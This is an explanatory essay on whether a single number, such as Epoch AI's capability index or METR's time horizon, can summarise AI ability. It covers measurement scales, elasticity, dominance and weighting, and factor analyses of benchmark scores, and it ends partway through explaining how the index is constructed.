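# Can one number describe an AI agent? What is lost when AI progress is summarised in a single measure

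## What a single number is asked to do

Researchers, companies and governments often describe an AI system, or the progress of AI as a whole, by a single number. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's scores on 41 tests into one measure of general capability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, defines the time horizon in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI agent is expected to succeed with a stated probability, usually 50 per cent. Both measures are scalars, meaning single numbers rather than lists or curves. A scalar is easy to plot, compare and put into an equation because it leaves out most of the detail. How useful it is depends on which details it leaves out and what someone wants to use it for.

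*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a drawing of a human and a robot who have each picked four apples. The robot is cheaper to run but can reach only the low branches. Their counts are equal, but their trees now differ, because the robot has thinned out the apples within its reach and left all the high ones. The count is enough for a farmer who sells apples by the crate, but a farmer deciding which worker should pick the next four needs to know where the remaining apples are, which the count doesn't show.

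The word "state" covers two things here. The first is the agent's ability, like a picker's reach, which goes with the picker to the next tree. The second is the state of the work, meaning everything about a partly solved problem that affects how much further effort will achieve. On a tree, this is the position of the unpicked apples, which remains for whoever picks next. "Four apples" can be a score for a picker or a measure of how far along the work on a tree is, and people easily shift from one reading to the other.

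Measures of AI divide in the same way. The ECI and the time horizon describe ability, while algorithmic efficiency describes the state of the work for a whole field. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute developers need to reach a given level of capability. As a simple version, the paper uses the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. That time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Cunningham and Shetty point out that most existing models of AI research represent the state of the work with one number of this kind. Their own apple-picking model uses two, the share of apples left within the robot's reach and the share left above it.

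### Agents and benchmarks

An agent is a language model together with a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and manages the loop in which it acts and sees the results. METR tests agents of this kind and chooses a scaffold for each model before the main run. Each result therefore measures the model and scaffold together, and the same model may do better or worse with another scaffold.

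An agent may also do better with more money. A METR review of capability measures starts by treating an agent's score *s* as a function of the resources *x* it uses, which can be dollars, time or tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). This function, *s*(*x*), can be called a performance curve. Humans have such curves too. Reporting one score for an agent means choosing one point on its curve, usually by setting a resource limit in advance.

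The scores mostly come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of marking them. A well-known one is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam published in 2020, on which random guessing earns 25 per cent. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-2 scored 32.4 per cent, GPT-3 43.9, GPT-4 86.4 in 2023 and GPT-4.1 90.2 in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93 per cent by answering correctly, and AI companies have stopped reporting MMLU results. Scores on other benchmarks also start near the minimum, climb, and then bunch together near the maximum, where the test can no longer separate a good model from a better one. This creates demand for a scale like the ECI, which allows comparison between models too far apart in time for any one benchmark to cover both.

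### Four jobs for one number

People put these numbers to at least four uses, which make quite different demands on them.

The least demanding use of a single number is to rank systems. Epoch AI scales the ECI so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. On this scale, OpenAI's o1 scores about 143, its successor o3 147 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 154. Someone who only wants to know which of two models is stronger can check which score is higher and ignore the size of the gap.

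A single number can also be used to predict results on a new task. Suppose an agent has a 50 per cent time horizon of four hours, and a company is considering it for a job that takes an expert forty minutes. If the horizon were the same for every kind of task, the company could expect the agent to succeed more often than not, without testing it. METR gives this as an advantage of measuring agents against human effort, provided the human-equivalent figure is stable across tasks. The ECI supports similar predictions, since Epoch AI publishes a curve for each benchmark showing the score it expects from a model at any given ECI. Forecasters do something similar for models that do not exist yet. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods of predicting agents' benchmark scores. Some predicted the score directly from a model's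 release date or training compute. Others first predicted an intermediate number and then calculated the benchmark score from it. That number was either an Elo rating, as used in chess, or the first principal component of the benchmark results, which is the weighted sum of scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models.

A third use, probably the most prominent in 2026, is to describe how fast AI is progressing. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (which work through a problem in writing before they answer) appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without that training. Another Epoch AI analysis dates a 90 per cent acceleration in the index to April 2024, and a 40 per cent acceleration in the time horizon to October of that year. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration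 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers Anthropic alone and used the company's own version of the ECI. In the passage quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores since October 2025 have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that a measure of how badly OpenAI's models predict text has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. These figures cover different developers and periods, so they need not agree. "Seven times faster" and "1.9 times faster" are also in different units, and a reader cannot convert one into the other without knowing how the two measures relate.

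The last use is as an input to a model of future progress. Cunningham and colleagues represent AI research as a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. They measure capability by the ECI. They calculate that if each extra point of ECI raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent, the loop would keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs, such as researchers and training compute. Any problem with the ECI's units therefore also affects the forecast.

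### When a summary is sufficient

Statisticians call a summary a sufficient statistic when it loses nothing relevant to the question. If someone tosses a coin a hundred times and gets sixty heads, and the tosses are independent, the total is all they need to estimate the coin's bias. To find out whether heads tend to come in streaks, they would need the order of the tosses, which the total leaves out. It therefore makes little sense to call a measure sufficient without naming the question.

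The share of tasks that an agent passes on a benchmark works the same way. METR tentatively suggests two conditions under which this share might be enough. One is that every task is equally valuable. The total then hides which tasks the agent passed, but this doesn't matter to a buyer who cares about total value. The other is that the tasks have the same order of difficulty for every agent. In the strictest version of this condition, an agent that passed 60 out of 100 tasks must have passed the 60 easiest, so a reader could work out every result from the total.

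An agent's score can also depend on how much is spent running it. If the score levels off early, so that ten dollars buys nearly the same result as a thousand, then the score at any reasonable budget describes the agent well enough for most purposes. If the score is still climbing at a thousand dollars, it describes the agent only at that budget, and a rival that scores lower there might score higher at ten thousand.

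In late 2026, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic debated a number that suits one job and fails at another. Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for doing things well, such as solving science problems or writing code. Pretraining loss, often expressed as perplexity, measures how poorly the model predicts text after pretraining, so lower is better. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed using it to compare developers and as a basis for shared safety standards, which could include limits that no developer would cross until it could monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, useful for example in forecasting how strong a model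 will be after pretraining, but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

One of them is that loss does not register anything the model learns from reinforcement learning. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, reports the figures from Kaplan's article, with capability on Anthropic's version of the ECI:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
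| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but differ by more than 15 points in capability. A cap on loss alone would have applied to GPT-4.5 before the stronger o3. Loss can still be used to track pretraining, because the gains it doesn't capture come from reinforcement learning, which happens later.

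### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Even a summary that keeps the right information may not allow the arithmetic people want to do with it. For example, a person who dips a hand into three bowls of water can rank them by temperature and label them 1, 2 and 3. The labels 1, 2 and 50 would record the same ranking, because only the order has meaning on an ordinal scale.

A Celsius thermometer gives more information. The step from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as the step from 20 to 30, and this remains true in Fahrenheit, where the three readings become 50, 68 and 86. Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales, which means that differences on them have meaning. Multiples don't, because the zero of each scale is a convention. In Celsius, 20 is twice 10, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Kelvin starts from absolute zero and is a ratio scale, on which multiples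 have meaning as well. In kelvins, water at 20 degrees Celsius is about 3.5 per cent hotter than water at 10.

Ranking needs only an ordinal scale. A claim that progress has sped up needs an interval scale, because it compares the gains made over two stretches of time. Epoch AI presents the ECI as an interval scale. In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, and while the slope of a trend has no meaning by itself, a change in slope indicates faster or slower progress. If Epoch AI doubled the size of the unit, 14 and 6 points a year would become 7 and 3, but the first rate would still be 2.3 times the second. Epoch AI chose the scores of 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5 for convenience, so it would be a mistake to say that GPT-5 is 15 per cent more capable.

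The time horizon is a length of time, with a true zero, so it makes sense to say that a horizon has doubled. The condition in Cunningham and colleagues' model has a difference on one side (one more point of ECI) and a percentage on the other (research productivity). Prediction depends less on the choice of scale than either of these, because a forecaster can stretch or squeeze the scale as long as the formula that turns the number into a predicted score changes to match.

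### Elasticity

Economists often prefer to describe how one quantity responds to another by percentages, because percentages do not depend on the units. The elasticity of an output *Y* with respect to an input *X* is the percentage change in *Y* that a one per cent change in *X* causes, with other inputs held fixed. As a formula,

ε = *d* log *Y* / *d* log *X* = (*dY*/*dX*) × (*X*/*Y*),

which is also the slope of the curve on a graph with logarithmic axes. Suppose that a crew gathers 400 apples in 100 hours and would gather 402 in 101 hours. One per cent more time brings half a per cent more apples, so the elasticity is 0.5. It makes no difference whether someone counts the time in hours or minutes, or the apples singly or by the dozen.

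The elasticity does depend on where the counting starts. If the farmer ignores the first 200 apples and counts only those beyond them, the same hour raises the crew's output from 200 to 202, and the elasticity becomes 1, even though the crew and the orchard haven't changed. Both quantities must therefore be measured on a ratio scale for an elasticity to be meaningful.

Elasticity generally varies along a curve, but for a power law, *Y* = *kX*<sup>*a*</sup>, it equals the exponent *a* everywhere. If *a* = 0.5, quadrupling the hours always doubles the apples picked, so one number completely describes the returns to effort. Economists who study innovation commonly assume constant elasticities when they relate research effort to the growth of knowledge. Cunningham and colleagues express the strength of each feedback loop in AI research as a product of elasticities, without assuming that these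 are constant. For individual agents, METR lists the elasticity of score with respect to spending as one possible measure of ability when the score keeps rising with the budget and follows a power law.

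## Whether AI ability has one dimension or several

Scales and elasticities both need a single quantity to apply to. An AI agent has many abilities, such as writing code, recalling chemistry and reading charts, and it isn't obvious that these combine into one quantity called capability. According to one argument, they don't, because one system indisputably outranks another only if it is at least as good on every ability. Otherwise the ranking depends on how much weight each ability gets, and no set of weights is the correct one. If this is right, any single number for ability depends on a choice of weights that someone else could reasonably have made differently.

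### Dominance and weights

Suppose three imaginary models have these scores out of 100 on a coding test and a law exam:

| Model | Coding | Law |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 50 |
| B | 60 | 65 |
| C | 85 | 70 |

Model C beats A and B at both skills, so a software company and a law firm would both choose it. Decision theorists call this dominance. A system with scores *a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a*<sub>*n*</sub> dominates one with scores *b*<sub>1</sub>, …, *b*<sub>*n*</sub> if *a*<sub>*i*</sub> ≥ *b*<sub>*i*</sub> for every skill *i*, and *a*<sub>*i*</sub> > *b*<sub>*i*</sub> for at least one. An ordinal scale for each skill is enough to establish dominance, because only the order of the scores matters.

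Neither model A nor model B scores higher on both coding and law, so ranking them requires a decision about how to combine their scores. If coding has a weight of *w* and law has a weight of 1 − *w*, A's weighted average is 50 + 30*w* and B's is 65 − 5*w*. The two are equal when *w* is 3/7, or about 0.43. A leads by 65 to 62.5 with equal weights, but B leads by 63.5 to 59 if the weight on coding is 0.3. Judging each model by its weaker skill, instead of an average, puts B ahead by 60 to 50.

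A law firm has good reason to give law a large weight, and a software company has good reason to give it a small one. On this argument, though, neither set of weights is right for someone who asks which model is more capable without a particular use in mind. A plain average has the same problem, because it also assigns weights by counting every test equally. On a leaderboard with two coding tests and one law exam, coding gets two thirds of the total weight.

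How much this matters in practice depends on how often dominance fails. If abilities were unrelated, it would nearly always fail when many skills were compared. For two systems picked at random and *n* unrelated skills, the chance that one dominates the other is 1/2<sup>*n*−1</sup>, which is a half for two skills and 1 in 512 for ten. If abilities instead rose and fell together perfectly, one of any two systems would dominate the other, and every set of weights would give the same order. The premise that someone has to choose weights would also fail if one underlying ability produced performance on every task, because the right number would then be the amount of that ability.

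### The case against linear models of intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, make the argument about intelligence in general. They object to what they call the linear model, on which all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, on one scale of intelligence. Narrow AI such as a chess program ranks below humans on this scale, artificial general intelligence about level with them, and superintelligence above. Forecasts that intelligence will grow exponentially often assume this model, since a curve of intelligence against time needs a single quantity on its vertical axis.

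Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. But there are a great many possible goals and environments, and there is no neutral way to sort them into types or to weight the types. Researchers could still list tasks, choose weights, and combine the scores with a formula that penalises serious incompetence. Such a "Model X" might give some system an intelligence of 3.56. Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different figure.

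Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that using human performance as the standard builds in whatever humans happen to be good at. People learn languages easily, but they reason poorly about abstract propositions and can hold very little in working memory. They can't sense electric fields in water, and most of their plans would fail at once in the deep sea. IQ tests have a related problem, because a high score in a person may go along with a wider set of abilities, while language models can score above the human average without having that wider set. An employer can therefore infer much less from a model's score than from the same score in a person.

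Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some tasks and worse than most people at others, in combinations that no human shows. The linear model implies that an image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle is far less intelligent than people who would never make that mistake. They point out that people fall for optical illusions, and nobody counts this as evidence against human intelligence. Excellent performance on one kind of test is equally weak evidence of broad ability.

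Some critics use the same point against warnings about superintelligence, which they think assume that intelligence is a simple quantity. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who give such a warning in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, respond on its website in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*. They agree that intelligence isn't a simple quantity, even in animals, but point out that humans are still far ahead of chimpanzees. Human intelligence put people on the moon despite its many limitations. They argue that an AI could also have limitations and still be as far ahead of humans as humans are of chimpanzees.

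On this reply, one side can be more capable overall without winning at everything, as long as it ranks higher under any weights someone would seriously propose. If model A in the example scored 64 in law instead of 50, it still wouldn't dominate B, but B would rank higher only if coding counted for less than about 5 per cent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could accept that some gaps are this lopsided, but they disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about what to expect. They think AI is much more likely to combine superhuman strengths with lasting weaknesses than to outperform people at virtually every intellectual task. A system with that mix could still be far ahead of humans in the sense Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, if its strengths were the ones that mattered most in a conflict.

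Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that reducing intelligence to one line loses a huge amount of information to the extent that the correlations between abilities are weak. Researchers can check how weak those correlations are for language models, because hundreds of models have been scored on the same tests.

### How principal component analysis works

Most of these checks use principal component analysis or the closely related factor analysis. Principal component analysis starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The analyst rescales every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark doesn't count for more just because its scores are more spread out. The first component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise making all the weights larger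 would increase the variance. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first. Later components are found the same way, each uncorrelated with all the earlier ones, until there are as many components as benchmarks.

With *K* benchmarks, the variances of the components add up to *K*, so dividing a component's variance by *K* gives its share of the total. In the simple case where every pair of benchmarks has the same positive correlation *r*, the first component is proportional to the plain average, and its share is

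(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*.

If two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.8, the first principal component explains 90 per cent of their variance. If *K* benchmarks are uncorrelated, it explains 1/*K* of the variance, which is 25 per cent for four benchmarks and about 3 per cent for thirty. A first component that explains 30 per cent of the variance would therefore be very weak evidence of a common dimension with four benchmarks, but much stronger evidence with thirty.

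Small tables also contain chance correlations, which researchers allow for with parallel analysis. They repeat the calculation on many tables of random numbers, each the same size as the original, and keep a component only if it is larger than its counterpart in 95 per cent of them. Unlike principal component analysis, factor analysis sets aside the variation peculiar to a single benchmark, including measurement error, and divides up only the variation that benchmarks share. A factor that accounts for 75 per cent of this shared variation may therefore account for a smaller share of the total.

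The idea of a single general ability comes from psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component of a set of human tests usually accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance.

### One large component

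For language models the figure is often higher. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used scores that Artificial Analysis had published by 6 July 2026. The company runs all the tests itself under the same conditions. Ninety-six model configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, had scores on all twelve benchmarks. The first component explained 79.4 per cent of the total variance, and parallel analysis retained no other. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79. If every pair of benchmarks had that correlation, the first component would explain 81 per cent by the formula above, which is close to the observed share.

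Zhu set out hypotheses and the thresholds they had to meet before the analysis. One was that the leading factor would account for more than half of the common variance, and it accounted for 74.5 per cent. Two other hypotheses failed. The first was that this share would fall by at least 15 points after an adjustment for the models' release dates. It fell by 14.9 points, with a 95 per cent interval from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7, so the narrow miss is weak evidence either way. The second was that, after the same adjustment, four benchmarks of professional or agentic work would form a separate factor. These included GDPval, in which judges compare models' work on tasks from paid occupations. Parallel analysis still found only one factor.

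Finally, Zhu tested whether several factors would predict a model's score on a held-out economic benchmark better than one index would. Three factors explained 81 per cent of the variance in the held-out scores, slightly more than the 77 per cent explained by a plain average of the other eleven benchmarks. The factors did better than the average with linear prediction methods, which fitted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees. Their advantage also extended to the non-economic benchmarks. The table therefore seems to contain some structure beyond the general factor, though too little for parallel analysis to detect in a sample of 96.

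Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* suggests what such extra structure might be. It analyses the data behind the ECI, restricted to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounts for only about half of the variance. Its main weights are all positive and fairly similar, so Epoch AI calls it general capability. The second component is only borderline significant. It has large positive weights on tests in which an agent operates a computer or does office work, and negative weights on video, visual reasoning and very hard mathematics. Epoch AI named it "Claudiness" because the five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five lowest are all from OpenAI.

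Krakauer looked at whether the general factor is getting weaker. The main analysis covers 19 models scored on five benchmarks of general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. The first component accounts for 90 per cent of the variance across all the models. Its share falls from 92 per cent among models from March 2023 to March 2024 to 77 per cent among those from the following six months. Krakauer attributes the fall to AI companies' use of different architectures and their growing specialisation.

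However, each of those two periods contains only seven models. In Krakauer's parallel analysis, the first component of random scores for seven models on five benchmarks explains more than about 58 per cent of the variance one time in twenty. Samples this small inflate the first component's share and make it imprecise, so a drop of 15 points could be chance. When four benchmarks are used, the share falls further after September 2024, to 64 per cent, but that figure comes from only four models. The second component did not pass parallel analysis in any sample large enough to test.

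Krakauer also subtracted the first component and examined the correlations in what remained. Seven of the ten were negative, which Krakauer reads as evidence that models gain one skill at the expense of another. But the subtraction itself produces much of this negative correlation. When the first component is close to a plain average, each model's five remainders must add up to about zero, and five quantities of equal variance that add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25. Krakauer's average was −0.24. The pattern among the pairs may still be meaningful, since competition mathematics and graduate science stayed positively correlated, as did school mathematics and coding.

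### The shared trend over time

Newer language models are better at nearly everything, so any two benchmarks will be correlated across a sample that covers several years, even if they test unrelated skills. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children because both grow with age.

The trend over time can make the general factor look much stronger than it is, but it doesn't account for the whole factor. In Krakauer's data, release date accounts for between 47 and 72 per cent of the variance in each benchmark. If the figure were 60 per cent for all five benchmarks and the skills were otherwise unrelated, every pair would have a correlation of 0.6, and the first component would account for 68 per cent of the variance without any common ability. The actual share was 90 per cent, and it fell to 77 per cent when Krakauer subtracted each benchmark's trend over time.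 After Zhu adjusted for date, the leading factor still accounted for 59.6 per cent of the common variance.

Size matters for older models in the same way that date does for recent ones. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied scores on 19 reasoning and language tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult problems for language models. The largest factor accounted for 72 per cent of the common variance, and Kearns concluded that it largely reflected the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a model. Controlling for size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so models that are better at one task still tend to be better at the others than models of the same size.

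The trend at least partly reflects real progress, since newer models have better training data and methods. As Zhu notes, adjusting for date removes this progress along with everything else that changes over time. The adjusted figures are the relevant ones for a buyer choosing between models released in the same month, but they leave out the shared improvement, which is a large part of what a historian of the field would need to explain.

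The trend also complicates comparisons with people. The first component explains 80 or 90 per cent of the variance among models, against 40 to 60 per cent among humans, but the difference may reflect the wide range of ability in the sample rather than models being more one-dimensional than people. A sample that runs from the models of 2023 to those of 2025 is more like a group that includes both toddlers and adults, in which almost any two mental tests would be highly correlated.

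### Which models and which tests

Height is a good guide to who will win a game of basketball between people picked off the street, and a much poorer guide within a professional league, where everyone is tall. Something similar happens when a sample contains only strong models. Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, measured this with effective dimensionality, which is the square of the number of benchmarks divided by the sum of the squared variances of the components. The result is 1 if a single component has all the variance, and it equals the number of benchmarks if all components are the same size. Wang calculated it for three sets of benchmarks, first with all the models and then with the half that had the highest average scores:

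| Benchmarks | All models | Top half |
|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard, version 2 (6 tests) | 1.88 (458 models) | 2.86 (229 models) |
| Both versions of that leaderboard (12 tests) | 2.11 (295 models) | 4.80 (148 models) |
| LiveBench (7 tests) | 2.63 (37 models) | 4.74 (19 models) |

The method itself causes part of this rise. Selecting models by their average score removes much of the variation in what the first component measures, and random error makes up more of the difference between models that are nearly equal. But people who compare leading models face the same situation, because someone else has already removed the weak ones from the list.

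Wang also split the twelve benchmarks at random into two groups of six, 500 times. In 92 per cent of the trials, the model that came first on one group did not come first on the other, and on average 2.83 of the top five models changed. Which model comes first therefore usually depends on the choice of tests, even though a single factor dominates the full table. Choosing which tests to average is a way of choosing weights, so this is the same problem as with models A and B, but with real scores.

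The results also depend on how varied the tests are. Wang used 31 benchmarks covering coding, mathematics, agents, images and writing, and found an effective dimensionality of 7.12 among 49 models. Krakauer's very high shares come from five text-only tests, whereas Epoch AI's lower one comes from a much more varied set. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75 per cent of the variance among 156 models on ten standard benchmarks, and treats this as a weakness of the benchmarks, too many of which measure the same thing. A dominant single factor can therefore reflect either the models' abilities or how people design tests.

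A more basic limitation of these methods is that an ability can show up as a factor only if the models in the sample differ in it. If every model could spell and none could tie a shoelace, neither ability would appear, however important it was. The ADeLe Team, which scores models on a fixed list of 18 abilities, regards this as a reason to define abilities in advance. It also sees this as one reason why earlier studies variously found one, two and three factors, since the groups of models kept changing and the tests covered too little. The number of factors also depends on the rule for counting them. Parallel analysis keeps five factors in Kearns's data and one in Zhu's, and Zhu cites a study that counted eight by a more lenient rule.

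Differences in training can also make models' rankings vary more from one benchmark to another. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) compares how 24 benchmarks rank 61 models. Without further training, the average agreement between two rankings was 0.52 on Kendall's τ, a measure that runs from −1 to 1. If there are no ties, this means that two benchmarks put about a quarter of all pairs of models in opposite orders. The researchers then gave every model the same training for each benchmark before testing it on that benchmark. The rankings now agreed closely, and the table of scores became "essentially rank one", meaning that multiplying one number for the model by one number for the benchmark nearly reproduces each score. Much of the original variation therefore seems to come from differences in how the models had been trained. One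 number might be enough for a developer deciding which model to train further, but a customer who uses a model as it comes still has to consider how its ranking varies between benchmarks.

### Adding people to the sample

All of these samples contain only models, but people and models find different things hard. Most people solve nearly all the abstract and visual puzzles in ARC-AGI and VPCT, and do little better than chance on the graduate-level science questions in GPQA. Many models do the opposite. No single scale of ability can reproduce both orders of difficulty. Fitting humans onto a one-dimensional version of the ECI meant leaving out eight benchmarks that people find easy.

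A four-axis version of the ECI from the summer of 2026 uses the same benchmarks but gives each test-taker four abilities instead of one. Each benchmark has four weights, which set how much each ability contributes to its score. The test-takers include nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. The axes can be named after the kinds of benchmarks that define them: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long practical tasks), and older question-answering tests. The four-axis version predicts held-out scores much better than a single index fitted to the same data.

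On this account, the best models of August 2026 were probably ahead of every human group in scientific knowledge and reasoning. On one set of chemistry questions, experts in the field scored 43 per cent and the best model scored 81, though such questions test breadth of recall more than skill at research. The best models were roughly level with skilled generalists on agentic work. On abstract puzzles they were probably ahead of average adults but behind experts. So a leading model may well have been ahead of an average adult on all three axes, while neither the model nor an expert was ahead of the other on all three.

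The evidence for exactly four axes is weaker than the evidence for more than one. Only 6 per cent of the table's cells contain a score, and a typical test-taker has about six scores. Repeated runs of the calculation on the scores alone produced different sets of axes. The runs agreed on the axes only after the analysts assumed that experts are at least as good as average people on every axis and that new models in a family tend to improve on their predecessors. The assumption about experts builds dominance among humans into the calculation. Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently and put the best models below average adults on abstract puzzles. The case for at least two axes needs only two tests that rank people and models in opposite orders.

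### Prediction and causes

People who build single indices mostly accept that ability has several dimensions. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who introduced the method behind the ECI in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, acknowledge that a single number cannot capture a model's capabilities cleanly. They used one anyway because it was simple and they wanted to see how well it would work. Fitted to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, it accounted for an average of 71 per cent of the variance on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81 per cent on those with more than 40. The exceptions were consistent with Epoch AI's findings. Several Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Some of Google's Gemini models showed the reverse.

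The index also predicts METR's time horizons well, although it was built without them. Ho and colleagues found that it explained 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithms of the time horizons, compared with a median of 62 per cent for single benchmarks with enough data. Combining many tests evidently cancels out some of their individual oddities.

High correlations also greatly weaken the argument about weights. If every pair among twelve benchmarks has a correlation of 0.79, the average for Zhu's benchmarks, then the average of any six has a correlation of about 0.96 with the average of the other six. Almost any sensible weights will therefore give almost the same ranking of a wide range of models, and GPT-5 ranks above GPT-4 under all of them. The weights start to matter when two models have similar scores, as Wang's random splits show, and this is often when people most want a ranking.

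A general factor can also account for most of the variance in scores on a particular test and still predict those scores with large errors. If it accounts for 80 per cent of the variance on some benchmark, the typical error in predicting a model's score is √0.2, or about 0.45, standard deviations. On a benchmark where models' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, that is about 9 points, which may be more than the difference between two models a company is considering.

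A high share also does not show why the scores are correlated. Krakauer compares this with an old dispute in psychology. The correlation between mental tests is well established, but researchers disagree about whether a single mental capacity causes it. In one rival account, each test uses many small processes, and scores are correlated because different tests use some of the same ones. Epoch AI distinguishes two possibilities for language models, which would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one ability underlies performance on unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work to improve each one.

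The two worlds differ in how models should perform on tasks that no developer has worked on. If a single ability lies behind the scores, a model that gains ten points on the ECI should also improve on those tasks. If developers have been raising each ability separately, it could gain the same ten points without improving on them. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's effort on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. A stronger test would be to write a benchmark for something unusual and see whether scores on it rise with the general factor. Outsiders would find this hard, because they don't know what was in the training data and so can't be sure which tasks are unusual for the models.

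## Whether a unit of capability means anything

Even if most of what AI models can do depended on a single ability, so that the models had a definite order from weakest to strongest, it would still be unclear how far apart they were.

The ECI and the time horizon are both meant to show how far apart models are as well as how they rank, but they give very different impressions of progress over the same years. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's time horizon as 4 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and 3 hours for GPT-5, from August 2025, a 45-fold increase. On the ECI's original scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, which looks like steady improvement. A reader has to know where the units come from to interpret either gap.

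### How Epoch AI builds the index

Ho and colleagues assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on three numbers:

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)).

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is its slope. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>) is the logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape and equals 1/2 at *x* = 0. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty therefore scores 50 per cent. The slope is steep if the questions are about equally hard, because a small improvement then takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

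Take an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, and a hard one with a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 2. The formula gives these scores:

| Model's capability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 3 | 95% | 50% |

Suppose a newer model has been run only on the hard benchmark and scored 88 per cent. Since σ(2) is 0.88, 2(*C* − 3) equals 2, so the model's capability is 4. It can then go on the same scale as an old model that has been run only on the easy benchmark. Epoch AI connects its benchmarks this way, through models that have been run on more than one of them.

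Nobody knows the capabilities, difficulties or slopes beforehand, so Ho and colleagues used a computer to search for the values that most closely reproduced 1,324 scores. Many sets of values do this equally well. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty changes none of the predicted scores, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Someone therefore has to choose a zero and a unit. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index instead fixes the scores of two models. Either choice leaves the relative sizes of the gaps between models unchanged, just as switching between Celsius and Fahrenheit does for gaps between temperatures.

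### Where the intervals come from

The relative sizes of the gaps depend on the logistic curve. Solving the formula for capability gives

*C* = *D* + (1/*α*) ln(score / (1 − score)).

On the easy benchmark, a rise from 73 to 88 per cent and a rise from 88 to 95 each count as one unit of capability. Nothing about the questions shows that these improvements are equal. If scores instead rose in a straight line with capability up to 100 per cent, the second improvement would be only about half as large as the first.

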